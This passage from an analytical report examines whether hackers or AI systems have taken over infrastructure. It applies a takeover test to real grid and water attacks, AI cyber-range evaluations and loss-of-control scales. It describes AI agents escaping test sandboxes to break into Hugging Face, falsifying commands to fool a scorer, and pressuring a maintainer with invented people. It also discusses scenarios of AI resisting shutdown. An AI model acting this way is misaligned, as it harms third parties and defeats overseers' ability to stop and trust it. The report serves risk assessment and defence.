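None of these attacks clearly met all three parts of the test on the same equipment at the same time. In Ukraine and Muleshoe, where the effects were visible, the attackers' command ended within about an hour. Stuxnet's lasted much longer because nobody knew to look for it. The third part of the test requires an attacker to keep command of a process while its operators know about the intrusion and are trying to end it, and the public accounts don't describe any attacker who did this.

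The Ukrainian and Polish attackers also gave up whatever command they had by destroying control equipment. This makes sense if the aim is to cause damage and slow repairs. The intruders in Poland reset devices, which erased traces of what they had done. An attacker who wants to run a grid has to keep its control equipment working, and the operators may be able to use that equipment to regain control. Destructive attacks may therefore provide little evidence of how well the same attackers could hold a system they wanted to keep.

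Manual operation ended the blackout in Ukraine and kept Norsk Hydro producing. In the American water attacks, according to American University, utilities shut down the control computers and sent staff to run equipment by hand. The FBI and EPA say the severity of each attack depended partly on whether the utility could do this. Hammer describes an earlier example near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. A controller at a water booster station displayed a message that it had been hacked, and staff disconnected it and ran the station manually.

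Returning to manual operation requires working machinery and people who can reach it. The Ukrainian engineers could restore power in six hours because the attackers had opened the breakers without wrecking them. The engineers had to visit substations that control rooms normally operated remotely, then run them by hand for more than two months. A utility with fewer trained staff or more sites to visit would have taken longer. American rules require gas pipeline companies to rehearse a return to manual operation, and the FBI and EPA advise water utilities to practise it too.

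But utilities save money through remote control partly by employing fewer people on site. Hammer notes that remote connections let a crew of two run a plant that once needed six. Two people may be enough on an ordinary day but too few to work every valve by hand during an attack. Cutting staff can therefore make a takeover easier, just as removing hand switches can.

The list of known attacks is also incomplete, which affects the verdicts. People notice a blackout or a locked controller at once, but they learn of covert command only if someone discovers it. Small plants may not have to report attacks, and the public knows about the British generator only because a newspaper reported it. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that visible attackers have not held on to infrastructure for long, but much weaker evidence about hidden attackers.

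### Access held in reserve

Volt Typhoon is a group of hackers that American agencies link to the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) says that the group had kept access for at least five years to some victims' information technology (IT) networks, which are separate from the operational technology that runs machinery. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations. CISA attributes the group's long concealment to two methods that do not depend on AI: using valid accounts and "living off the land", which means working with tools already on the victim's computers.

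By the three-part test, Volt Typhoon controlled none of this infrastructure. The agencies describe years of access to networks, but they do not report that the group operated any pump or breaker, or that operators lost control. They still regard the access as preparation for an attack. TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years* quotes their "high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to move from IT networks to operational technology. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA), the group wanted to be ready for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis.

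The agencies based this judgement partly on the group's behaviour, which did not look to them like espionage. OODA Loop, a security news site, reported that the activity exposed so far did amount to espionage. It also quoted John Hultquist of Mandiant, who saw the group's interest in operational technology as a sign that it intended to cause major shutdowns. These views are compatible, since a group can collect information now and use it for sabotage later. But the group had not yet shut anything down, so the evidence that it intended to comes from its choice of targets.

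The main argument for treating such access as control is that its holder can use it as a threat. If a government learns that a rival can shut off the water in several of its cities, it might give way in a dispute while the pumps are still working normally. The rival would then have got what it wanted without sending the pumps a command.

A country that responds only when an attacker issues commands will have missed most of the time in which it could have removed the intruder. Intruders probably first entered the Ukrainian power companies' networks in May 2014, about 19 months before the blackout, and then needed only an afternoon to cut off the power. At the Polish heat and power plant, the first suspicious activity dates from March 2025, nine months before the attempt to erase its computers, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers did both.

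Nobody knows whether access held in reserve would work. An intruder in a water company's office network still has to reach the controllers, understand the process they run and prevent staff from overriding the commands. At the Polish plant, the intruders had obtained privileged accounts that let them move freely through the network, but security software blocked them when they tried to use that access. Defenders can also remove access before anyone uses it. OODA Loop reported that the US Justice Department had dismantled part of Volt Typhoon's infrastructure the week before CISA published its warning.

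A threat also works only if the target knows about it, which gives defenders a reason to search for the intruder. But searching may not end the threat, because the attacker need not say which systems it has entered. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department. A government might remove intruders from a thousand of these systems and still not be sure it had found every intruder.

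It seems best not to call this control, because the threat influences the government's decisions while the operators still run the pumps. If influencing the government also counted as control of the water supply, an engineer could not tell from the word whether there is an intruder to override. But recording only a network intrusion would understate the danger. "Access held in reserve" can be a separate verdict, like covert command, with a note of how far the access reaches and whether the attacker has shown that it works.

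On the published evidence, Volt Typhoon's access was several steps short of command. The Siemens case of August 2026 was closer in one respect, because the AI-generated tools could change a controller's memory and program, but American agencies still described that activity as reconnaissance and capability development. A demonstration of control would change the assessment more than either case. If an intruder stopped one city's pumps for a minute and then threatened ten other cities, the first city would have suffered a brief manipulation of control. The other ten would still be running their own pumps, but would have good reason to test their manual switches that day.

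## Establishing what part the AI plays

The three-part test of takeover treats human and AI attackers alike, but the AI's role still matters to anyone trying to end the attack. Responders can stop a model that a criminal is directing by stopping the criminal, but if nobody is directing it, they have to find the computers it runs on.

An AI can play four parts. It may advise a human attacker, who decides which advice to use and gives the commands. It may carry out the attack itself for a person who can stop it. It may attack without authorisation when its developer cannot stop it promptly. Or a water company may hand its pumps to an AI system and later find that staff cannot run them without it.

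| What the AI does | Who controls the AI | Who commands the plant | Have people lost control of the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an attacker | The attacker | The attacker, if the attack succeeds | No |
| Attacks under orders | The attacker, who can stop it | The attacker, through the AI, if the attack succeeds | No |
| Attacks without authorisation | Nobody, until someone manages to stop it | The AI, if the attack succeeds | Yes |
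| Runs a plant that depends on it | The operators, as long as it follows their instructions | The operators, through the AI, until it stops following instructions | Yes, once it stops following instructions and staff cannot manage without it |

An AI that gives advice or follows orders can help somebody take over a power grid without anyone losing control of the AI. When an AI attacks without authorisation and seizes the grid, its developer loses control of the AI and the operators lose control of the grid. The operators may not know which developer to call. If a plant's operators can run it only through an AI, they can lose control of the AI and the plant at once.

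That can happen without anyone attacking a plant. The company itself gave the AI its passwords and permission to switch equipment, so security staff have no break-in to detect.

Criminals can download an open-weight model, one that its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on their own computers to carry out a cyberattack. The developer did not authorise the attack and cannot stop it, but the criminals can, so the model is attacking under their orders.

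### Advice to a human attacker

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help analyse the part about a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what the company learned from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

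The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude found a server that connects it with the control systems and rated the server a valuable target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. Claude then made an automated attempt to guess the server's password. The attempt failed, the utility kept control of its pumps, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the utility's operational technology.

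Claude's part is harder to classify. Dragos calls it the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion because it wrote, tested and revised the attacker's tools, including a script of 17,000 lines. On the office network, Claude's role amounted to attacking under orders. Its most important contribution to the attempt on the plant was closer to advice, since it told the attacker, who did not understand industrial equipment, that some might be within reach. The GPT models mostly processed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

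Claude identified the server without being told to look for one, but taking initiative within a task is not loss of control over AI. The attacker had asked for information about the network and got it. Nothing in Dragos's account suggests that Claude would have continued if told to stop.

Much more evidence on AI as an adviser comes from a study published in October 2026, in which the cybersecurity company Frenos tested ten models on industrial targets. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down the 16,980 tests into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. The best three models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts.

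The other models did far worse. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three models that Frenos also placed at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts, compared with 36.2 percent for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2 percent for the best American one. Frenos has not named any of the models, so outsiders cannot check or explain this ranking.

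Producing a workable plan falls far short of controlling a pump. Frenos gave the models information about their targets and ran the tests in simulation. It reported that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and the study does not show that an AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The attacker in Monterrey also had a sensible plan but could not get past a login page. Frenos sells security, which gives it an interest in alarming results, though its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better set-up might have raised the scores.

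Poor advice can do damage too. Sabin points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an attack that fails may interrupt a service. An attacker who follows a flawed plan may stop a water plant without being able to run it, which would be severe disruption.

The evidence on Iranian hackers is more recent and less complete. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* relays reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, has built AI models into its attack systems. Researchers believe the group was behind two waves of attacks on industrial systems in Europe, directly or through others. One wave, in October 2026, hit more than 700 businesses in France, where refrigeration stopped, food spoiled and fires broke out. The researchers also found possible links between the attackers' tools and servers running Claude, but nobody has proved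 that the model was used in the attacks.

Researchers at the Israeli security company Claroty used AI to repeat a study of industrial cooling systems in 28 minutes. The original study had taken about six months. If CyberAv3ngers used a model in the same way, it would have saved the group months of reading, but people would still have chosen the targets and given the commands.

### Attacks under human orders

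The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a cyber range called Cooling Tower to test whether a model can attack industrial equipment without help. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. According to The Decoder, it represents the kind of technology used in power plants and factories. AISI's staff set the task and can end the run, so the model is attacking on their instructions.

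In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the part that imitates ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, and no model had succeeded by then, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

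That changed in May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* confirmed that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A result from April was already out of date, even though the model's name had not changed and Anthropic had not released a successor.

Three successes in ten attempts could be enough for an attacker if nobody is watching, since the model can try again. In a real plant, the seven failures might alert the staff. Cooling Tower cannot show which would happen, because AISI runs its attacks on small, undefended networks, gives the model access at the start, and does not penalize it for actions that would set off alarms.

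A completed run is therefore evidence about only one part of the takeover test, the attacker's ability to issue commands that take effect in the process. The range has no defenders and no operators who can switch to manual operation, so it cannot show whether operators could override those commands or whether the model would withstand attempts to remove it. It also cannot show how long a plant would be out of service, because damaged equipment in a simulation doesn't have to be physically replaced.

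Later models have done well on a harder range that imitates a company instead of a plant. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

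The goal in Zero Energy was administrative control of a research department's computers, so the models had no pump or circuit breaker to operate. The result still matters for infrastructure because the office side of the network stopped Mythos Preview in April, and a model that can get through a well-protected office network has one fewer obstacle to reaching a plant.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for these runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and that a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert team to notice something. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up but warned against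 taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published a study in October 2026 that used a setting closer to a real plant. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models met all eight objectives the firm had set. One model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the zone where the controllers are. In the final test, a model gained administrative control of the robotic arm and moved it.

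Physical equipment responded to an AI's commands in that laboratory, so the study is better evidence than Cooling Tower that a model can command a process. One model also found a position from which it could have sent commands to fourteen devices while the operators' screens showed false information, which would be covert command. The study provides a little evidence about overriding, because in one run a local setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, as a hand switch at a pumping station might. But neither Help Net Security nor InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes staff trying to take the equipment back, so the study does not show whether the models could have kept control.

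InfoCom reports that the models needed a person's approval before exploiting a weakness or moving anything, which gave the testers firm control. A real attacker might drop the approvals to save time and rely on being able to interrupt the model. That control is weaker, particularly if the whole intrusion takes 16 minutes and the attacker is not watching, so an AI can begin an attack under orders and continue beyond them.

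Defenders use AI in this role too. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, so that operators could find weaknesses before attackers did.

Attackers have begun to use such tools outside laboratories. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use language models to automate stages of an attack. Some victims were critical infrastructure organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA did not say how many incidents there were, and the article mentions none in which the tools gave an attacker command of a plant.

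CISA also says that these tools make attackers faster and let them reach more targets, but do not change their techniques. The AI's part is therefore hard to establish from the victim's side. A breaker opens the same way whether a person or a model sent the command, and the traces on the network may look the same. High speed is a clue, but ordinary scripts are also fast. Investigators could describe what Claude did in Mexico because they had the attacker's files. Without such files, or records from the company whose model the attackers used, investigators may have to leave the AI's part as "unknown", as it is for the American water attacks of 2026.

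### Attacks that nobody authorised

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform widely used in the AI industry, without any person telling them to. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, which draws on accounts from OpenAI, the evaluation organisation METR and news outlets, says OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents got onto the public internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect this until 19 July.

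For eight days, OpenAI did not know that its agents had left the test and broken into another company, so it could not have stopped them promptly. This is different from a case in which agents ignore an order to stop. The operators of the pumping station under covert command are in a similar position to OpenAI, because they have a working switch but no reason to turn it.

The incident was a loss of control over AI, at least for a time, but the agents did not take control of infrastructure. A failure of Hugging Face would inconvenience many developers without endangering a country's water or power. The published account also does not say that its staff were locked out or that the agents ran the platform. Investigators found that the agents had falsified commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed, but this deception was aimed narrowly at the test's automatic scorer.

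AISI had its own incident the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which had open internet access and no filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

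AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first security alert. It could still shut the agents down, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, so some of the actions came days before the alert. According to the report, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

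The incident involved no plant or essential service, but it shows that stopping an AI may not undo what it has started. One agent left public instructions for others to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what remained. At a power company, an altered controller program could likewise keep moving equipment after someone shut down the AI that altered it.

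Neither incident fully fits the description of an AI that its developer cannot promptly stop. Both organisations were slow to notice, but AISI acted quickly once it did. Neither account describes an AI that keeps running despite determined efforts to shut it down, which would be much more serious.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a scale for tracking this danger five months before the July incidents. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) bases the scale on a method intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. The level of warning depends on where these appear and how often.

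| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours, in research or in use |
| 1 | Behaviours only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
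| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale |

AISI's incident is hard to place on this scale. It happened during a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents tried to deceive real people. The main agent combined deception with manipulation, used accounts it had no permission to create, and, when somebody challenged it, edited its earlier messages to look harmless. Those are features of level 4, but AISI found no resulting harm, and such incidents are not widespread.

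The scale measures how much control people have over AI, not who controls a plant, so a takeover carried out by a model that follows instructions could leave the warning level unchanged. Level 5 comes closest to the takeover test because corrective measures no longer work at that level, much as efforts to remove the attacker fail in a takeover. But an AI could reach level 5 without gaining any access to a power station.

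### Is talk of autonomous takeover a distraction?

Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, which defends industrial systems, warns that catastrophic scenarios about fully independent AI can draw attention away from attacks that are already happening. *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, an account of a *Financial Times* analysis in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that he expects people to die as a result of cyberattacks on operational technology. He is concerned that hostile groups will feed years of experience, such as what they learned from attacking Ukraine's grid, into AI models and so attack on a larger scale.

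The record of actual attacks supports him. Dragos says that in its investigations it has found no attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and that current models offer no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. Charl van der Walt's team at Orange Cyberdefense, another security company, counted about 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026, and none of those it analysed was a fully automated attack coordinated by AI. A water company with a small budget would do better this month to change its default passwords than to plan for an AI that nobody controls.

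But these observations concern people who attack deliberately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a laboratory's own test, and a company that tracks hostile groups would have had little reason to expect them. Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that infrastructure operators should treat the escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as near-misses. In his view, the agents carried out sophisticated attacks as a side effect of pursuing another goal. He adds that AI can now find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an intrusion and recover from it.

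"Near-miss" may be too strong, since the agents would have needed several more steps to move any machinery. Hugging Face is an internet company, and a pumping station's equipment works differently. Still, there is one less reason to dismiss the subject, because an AI has now attacked a real organisation when nobody wanted it to.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a danger between the two positions. His reasonable worst case is an accidental attack, partly driven by AI, that spreads uncontrollably through vulnerable systems around the world. Ambulances would have to turn back, and shops could not take payments. He compares it to NotPetya, malware linked to Russia that spread beyond Ukraine, its first target, in 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage.

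Such an attack would start under human orders and continue without them, so the people responsible could not call it off. It would also cause severe disruption in many places at once. But it would not be a takeover, because nobody, human or AI, would be running the hospitals or the shops. NotPetya spread beyond its intended target without any AI, which suggests that an attack can do so without a particularly capable model. Lee's objection to stories about machines seizing control therefore does not apply to Martin's scenario, in which nobody is in control.

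### When a plant depends on its AI

Suppose a water company lets an AI system recommend pump settings, and an operator approves each one. The recommendations are good, so after a year the company lets the system apply them itself. The experienced operators retire, the company does not replace them, and nobody tests the hand switches. Eventually the AI is the only thing that can keep the tank at the right level.

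The company has not yet lost control in either sense. As long as the AI follows instructions, the operators command the pumps through it. They lose control when they need something that the AI does not do. If it starts holding the tank too low and ignores corrections, they can switch it off, but then the pumps stop and nobody knows how to run them without it. The AI stays in place because the town needs water, not because it has resisted anyone.

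This case nearly meets the takeover test. The AI controls the pumps, the staff cannot override it, and they cannot remove it without stopping the supply. But the test also requires an attacker, and here the company put the AI in that position. "Operators' loss of control" is a more accurate term for the situation at the pumps. The case is also a loss of control over AI, because people can no longer direct the system or shut it down without unacceptable consequences.

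Evidence for this role is mostly indirect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine in which complex systems behaved in ways their operators could not correct in time. They expect loss of control over AI to emerge gradually in most cases, as models gain influence over more decisions. The accidents show that automation can act too fast for the people supervising it, but not that a modern AI has yet made a utility's staff unable to run their plant.

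Reducing dependence is not always the safe choice. Hammer notes that since 2022, American rules have required large new gas pipelines to have remote or automatic valves that can isolate a ruptured section within 30 minutes. A plant can reasonably depend on a machine for a task that urgent. At the pumping station, people have time to act, provided that somebody still knows what to do.

A company can test whether it has reached this point before anything goes wrong, which is rarely possible with an attack. It can switch the AI off on a quiet day, with the tank full and an engineer from the supplier standing by, and see whether the crew can keep the town supplied until the next morning.

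## How large and how lasting the loss must be

How serious a takeover is depends on how many people rely on the system and how long the attacker can keep it. An intruder who holds one pumping station against its staff for a week has taken it over, but most of the country would not notice. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues published the most detailed attempt so far to grade losses of control by scale and duration. They were studying loss of control over AI, but two of their cases involve power grids and other essential systems, so their method can be tested on infrastructure.

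### Severity, persistence and three degrees

The researchers started with 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that explained in detail how an AI could bring about a particular outcome, then checked each against the definitions of loss of control over AI in the EU's Code of Practice, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill. Forty scenarios met at least one definition, but only twelve of these described the outcome precisely enough to estimate its cost.

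Four of the twelve end in human extinction and two in engineered pandemics. War, economic disruption, a cybersecurity incident and mass manipulation account for one each. The other two, both from a 2025 article by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, describe disruption of national infrastructure.

In one of these, American utilities give control of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. The systems black out customers to balance supply and demand, take control of power plants, and by 2028 some block human intervention entirely. In the other, an AI sold as a security product spreads through government, banking, healthcare and transport. It treats human delay as a risk and shutdown attempts as threats, and it locks administrators out.

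Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how hard it is to stop the harm and recover control. Stix and colleagues divide persistence into the difficulty of preventing further damage by the AI and the difficulty of interrupting harm already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones back up. The years engineers might spend replacing wrecked transformers on a power grid would therefore not count toward persistence.

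They use the two measures to define three degrees. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, though doing so may take a lot of resources. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the twelve scenarios are Bounded, four are Strict, and none is a Deviation. The researchers infer from this that writers on the subject don't have small incidents in mind.

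### A scale in dollars

Stix and colleagues use economic cost to stand for both severity and persistence. The costs range from billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, so they convert them to a scale from 0 to 100 using logarithms, which count powers of ten:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of one dollar scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Every ten points multiply the cost by about 30.

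The boundary between Deviation and Bounded comes from a 2011 exercise in which American government officials listed the kinds of event that could test the whole country's preparedness and set minimum losses for many of them. The highest minimum was $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjust for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The logarithm of 1.4 billion is about 9.15 and that of 550 trillion is about 14.74. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by 100 gives a boundary of 62.

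A boundary at 62 corresponds to a cost of $1.4 billion, about one four-hundred-thousandth of the cost at the top of the scale, so it excludes less than it may appear to. The table applies the formula to the boundary, some of the researchers' cost estimates and a lower American threshold.

| Event or threshold | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| American threshold for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure | $100 million | 54 |
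| Boundary between Deviation and Bounded | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI hacks computers to run copies of itself and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems impose blackouts in the EU and United States | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| A security AI locks administrators out across the United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
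| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The email assistant scores higher than an AI that copies itself onto other people's computers, steals from financial systems and harasses anyone who tries to stop it. The assistant's cost is that of the medical care needed if an additional 1% of American adults developed an anxiety disorder. The harm is real, but nobody would need to fight the assistant for control of anything.

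### The wrong line for a power grid

The $1 billion minimum applies to cyberattacks on data. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (Department of Homeland Security, 2011) sets a much lower threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, at one death or $100 million in losses. An attack on a power grid that killed ten people and cost $500 million would therefore be a national-level event for the department. It would score 59 on the Apollo scale and count as a Deviation.

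This problem is easy to fix. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025), a summary of the study, says the degrees are meant to be "approximate rather than numerically sharp". Anyone grading an attack on a plant could use the department's lower figure, which would put the boundary at about 55 after the same adjustment for inflation.

Deaths are harder to handle. For its most lethal scenarios, the study uses an estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner that values each life at $50,000. At that value, 28,000 people would have to die before their deaths alone reached $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues do not apply this figure to smaller attacks. American regulators commonly use more than $10 million per life, at which 140 deaths would be enough. A deadly attack's grade should not depend so heavily on the value chosen for a life.

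The Department of Homeland Security considered six kinds of harm: loss of life, injury and illness, direct economic cost, displacement of people, psychological distress and environmental damage. It reported them separately, without converting deaths into dollars, because it judged that combining them into one figure was infeasible.

The government also found it hard to estimate the losses themselves. *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft, lists deaths, injuries and economic losses from a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as "not determined". The only numbers for such an attack are for people forced from their homes for two days or more, with a best estimate of 400. A companion document, *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), lists electric grid failure among the events that the project team lacked the time or data to assess quantitatively.

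### What one figure hides

Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Every scenario on their graph therefore has the same score on both axes, and the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but lasting. They defend this by citing evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more, and consider the two measures nearly equivalent for the twelve scenarios they plotted.

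That reasoning works when harm builds up over time, but not when an attacker keeps the service running. Suppose an intruder controls a country's water pumps for five years, defeats every attempt at removal and keeps every tank full. If the only cost is $10 million spent on those attempts, the event scores 47 and counts as a Deviation, a category for events that are relatively easy to contain. An attack that destroys $5 billion worth of transformers in a minute and then ends would score 66 and count as Bounded, although there would be no attacker left to contain.

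The cost estimate for the blackout scenario has the same weakness. The researchers assume that between 5 and 15 percent of electricity demand in the EU and the United States goes unmet for three months. They then multiply the missing electricity by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, a range drawn from the estimated cost of outages lasting 8 to 16 hours. This gives between $0.82 trillion and $3.69 trillion, with a midpoint of $2.26 trillion. (The appendix prints the lower figure as billions, but the midpoint only works if it is trillions.)

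The calculation does not depend on who controls the grid. If governments had rationed the same amount of electricity during a fuel shortage, the cost and the score would be the same. The calculation also assigns the same cost to an hour without power in the third month as in the first, even though a hospital might have run out of generator fuel by then.

The researchers use hurricanes to estimate the damage in the lockout scenario. Hurricane Maria caused about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87 percent of the island's annual output. The same share of US output would be $25.4 trillion, while a similar calculation for Hurricane Sandy gives $1.28 trillion. The score is based on the average of the two. Hurricanes are a reasonable guide to what closed ports and hospitals cost, but in the scenario the AI has embedded itself in firmware and backups and resists removal. It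 would have to be removed from the control system before repairs could begin, and the estimate doesn't account for this.

The American *Strategic National Risk Assessment* could also miss a lasting takeover, because the Department of Homeland Security included only events with a distinct beginning and end, and an ongoing takeover has no end yet. Its measure of psychological distress counts five distressed people for every death, one for every injury and one for every two people displaced, then multiplies the total by up to 1.3 for unfamiliar events. If an attacker held a city's water supply without killing, injuring or displacing anyone, the formula would give zero even if residents were frightened.

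### Catastrophe without extinction

The hardest case to place among the three degrees is an attacker who seizes infrastructure permanently without causing mass death. The case is not Bounded, because people cannot contain it. It also falls short of the top of the dollar scale, because humanity and most of its wealth survive. Stix and colleagues set their upper boundary at existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. That description would cover a permanent worldwide seizure, but their cost estimates do not.

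The gap is partly deliberate, since the study excludes human disempowerment from its scope because the concept is uncertain. Even so, two of the four Strict scenarios involve it. The philosopher Leonard Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which "permanently, humanity is unable to determine its own future". Another philosopher, Joseph Carlsmith, calls extinction "one salient route" to disempowering humans. Neither definition requires anyone to die, but the study counts the loss in both scenarios as extinction. For Dung's scenario, this follows his view that extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment.

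Carlsmith's argument has one step in which AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and a separate step that counts this as an existential catastrophe. A reader could accept the first and reject the second, for instance by imagining AI rulers who govern well.

Definitions of global catastrophe suggest other thresholds for the size of the loss. American law describes global catastrophic risk in terms of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković give rough bounds: ten thousand deaths or $10 billion in damage would not be a global catastrophe, while ten million deaths or $10 trillion would. They leave the range in between vague.

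On the Apollo scale, $10 billion scores 68 and $10 trillion scores 88. The blackout scenario falls in the vague range between them. The lockout scenario exceeds $10 trillion, but its cost estimate assumes the damage is confined to the United States, so whether the catastrophe is global is debatable.

Existential catastrophe is a much higher standard. Bostrom's definition covers the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he includes a world locked permanently into a terrible form of government. A catastrophe that most people survive could meet either definition. Even a permanent seizure of one country's grid would fall well short, because the rest of humanity could carry on and perhaps help.

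Some incident scales come closer to covering a takeover without bloodshed. Gruetzemacher (2026) classifies incidents by how hard it is to regain control, which can be impossible even if nobody has died. The highest warning level proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also requires large-scale harm, so a takeover that harmed nobody would not clearly reach it.

### Spare capacity and stored supplies

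None of these lines sets how large or how long a takeover must be before it matters to the public. Two comparisons answer this better than a sum of money does. The first, for size, is between what the attacker holds and the spare capacity that could replace it. Poland's grid, for example, could have coped with losing all the wind and solar farms attacked in 2025. But if one pumping station supplies an entire town and no other can reach it, holding that station is enough to threaten the town.

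Duration should be judged by comparing how long the attacker can keep control with how long people can manage without the service. If a town's tank holds twelve hours of water, staff who regain the pumps after eleven hours have prevented a shortage, but an attacker who holds them for a day can leave the town without water. Losing the pumps for a day would matter much less to a town with a week's supply in an uphill reservoir.

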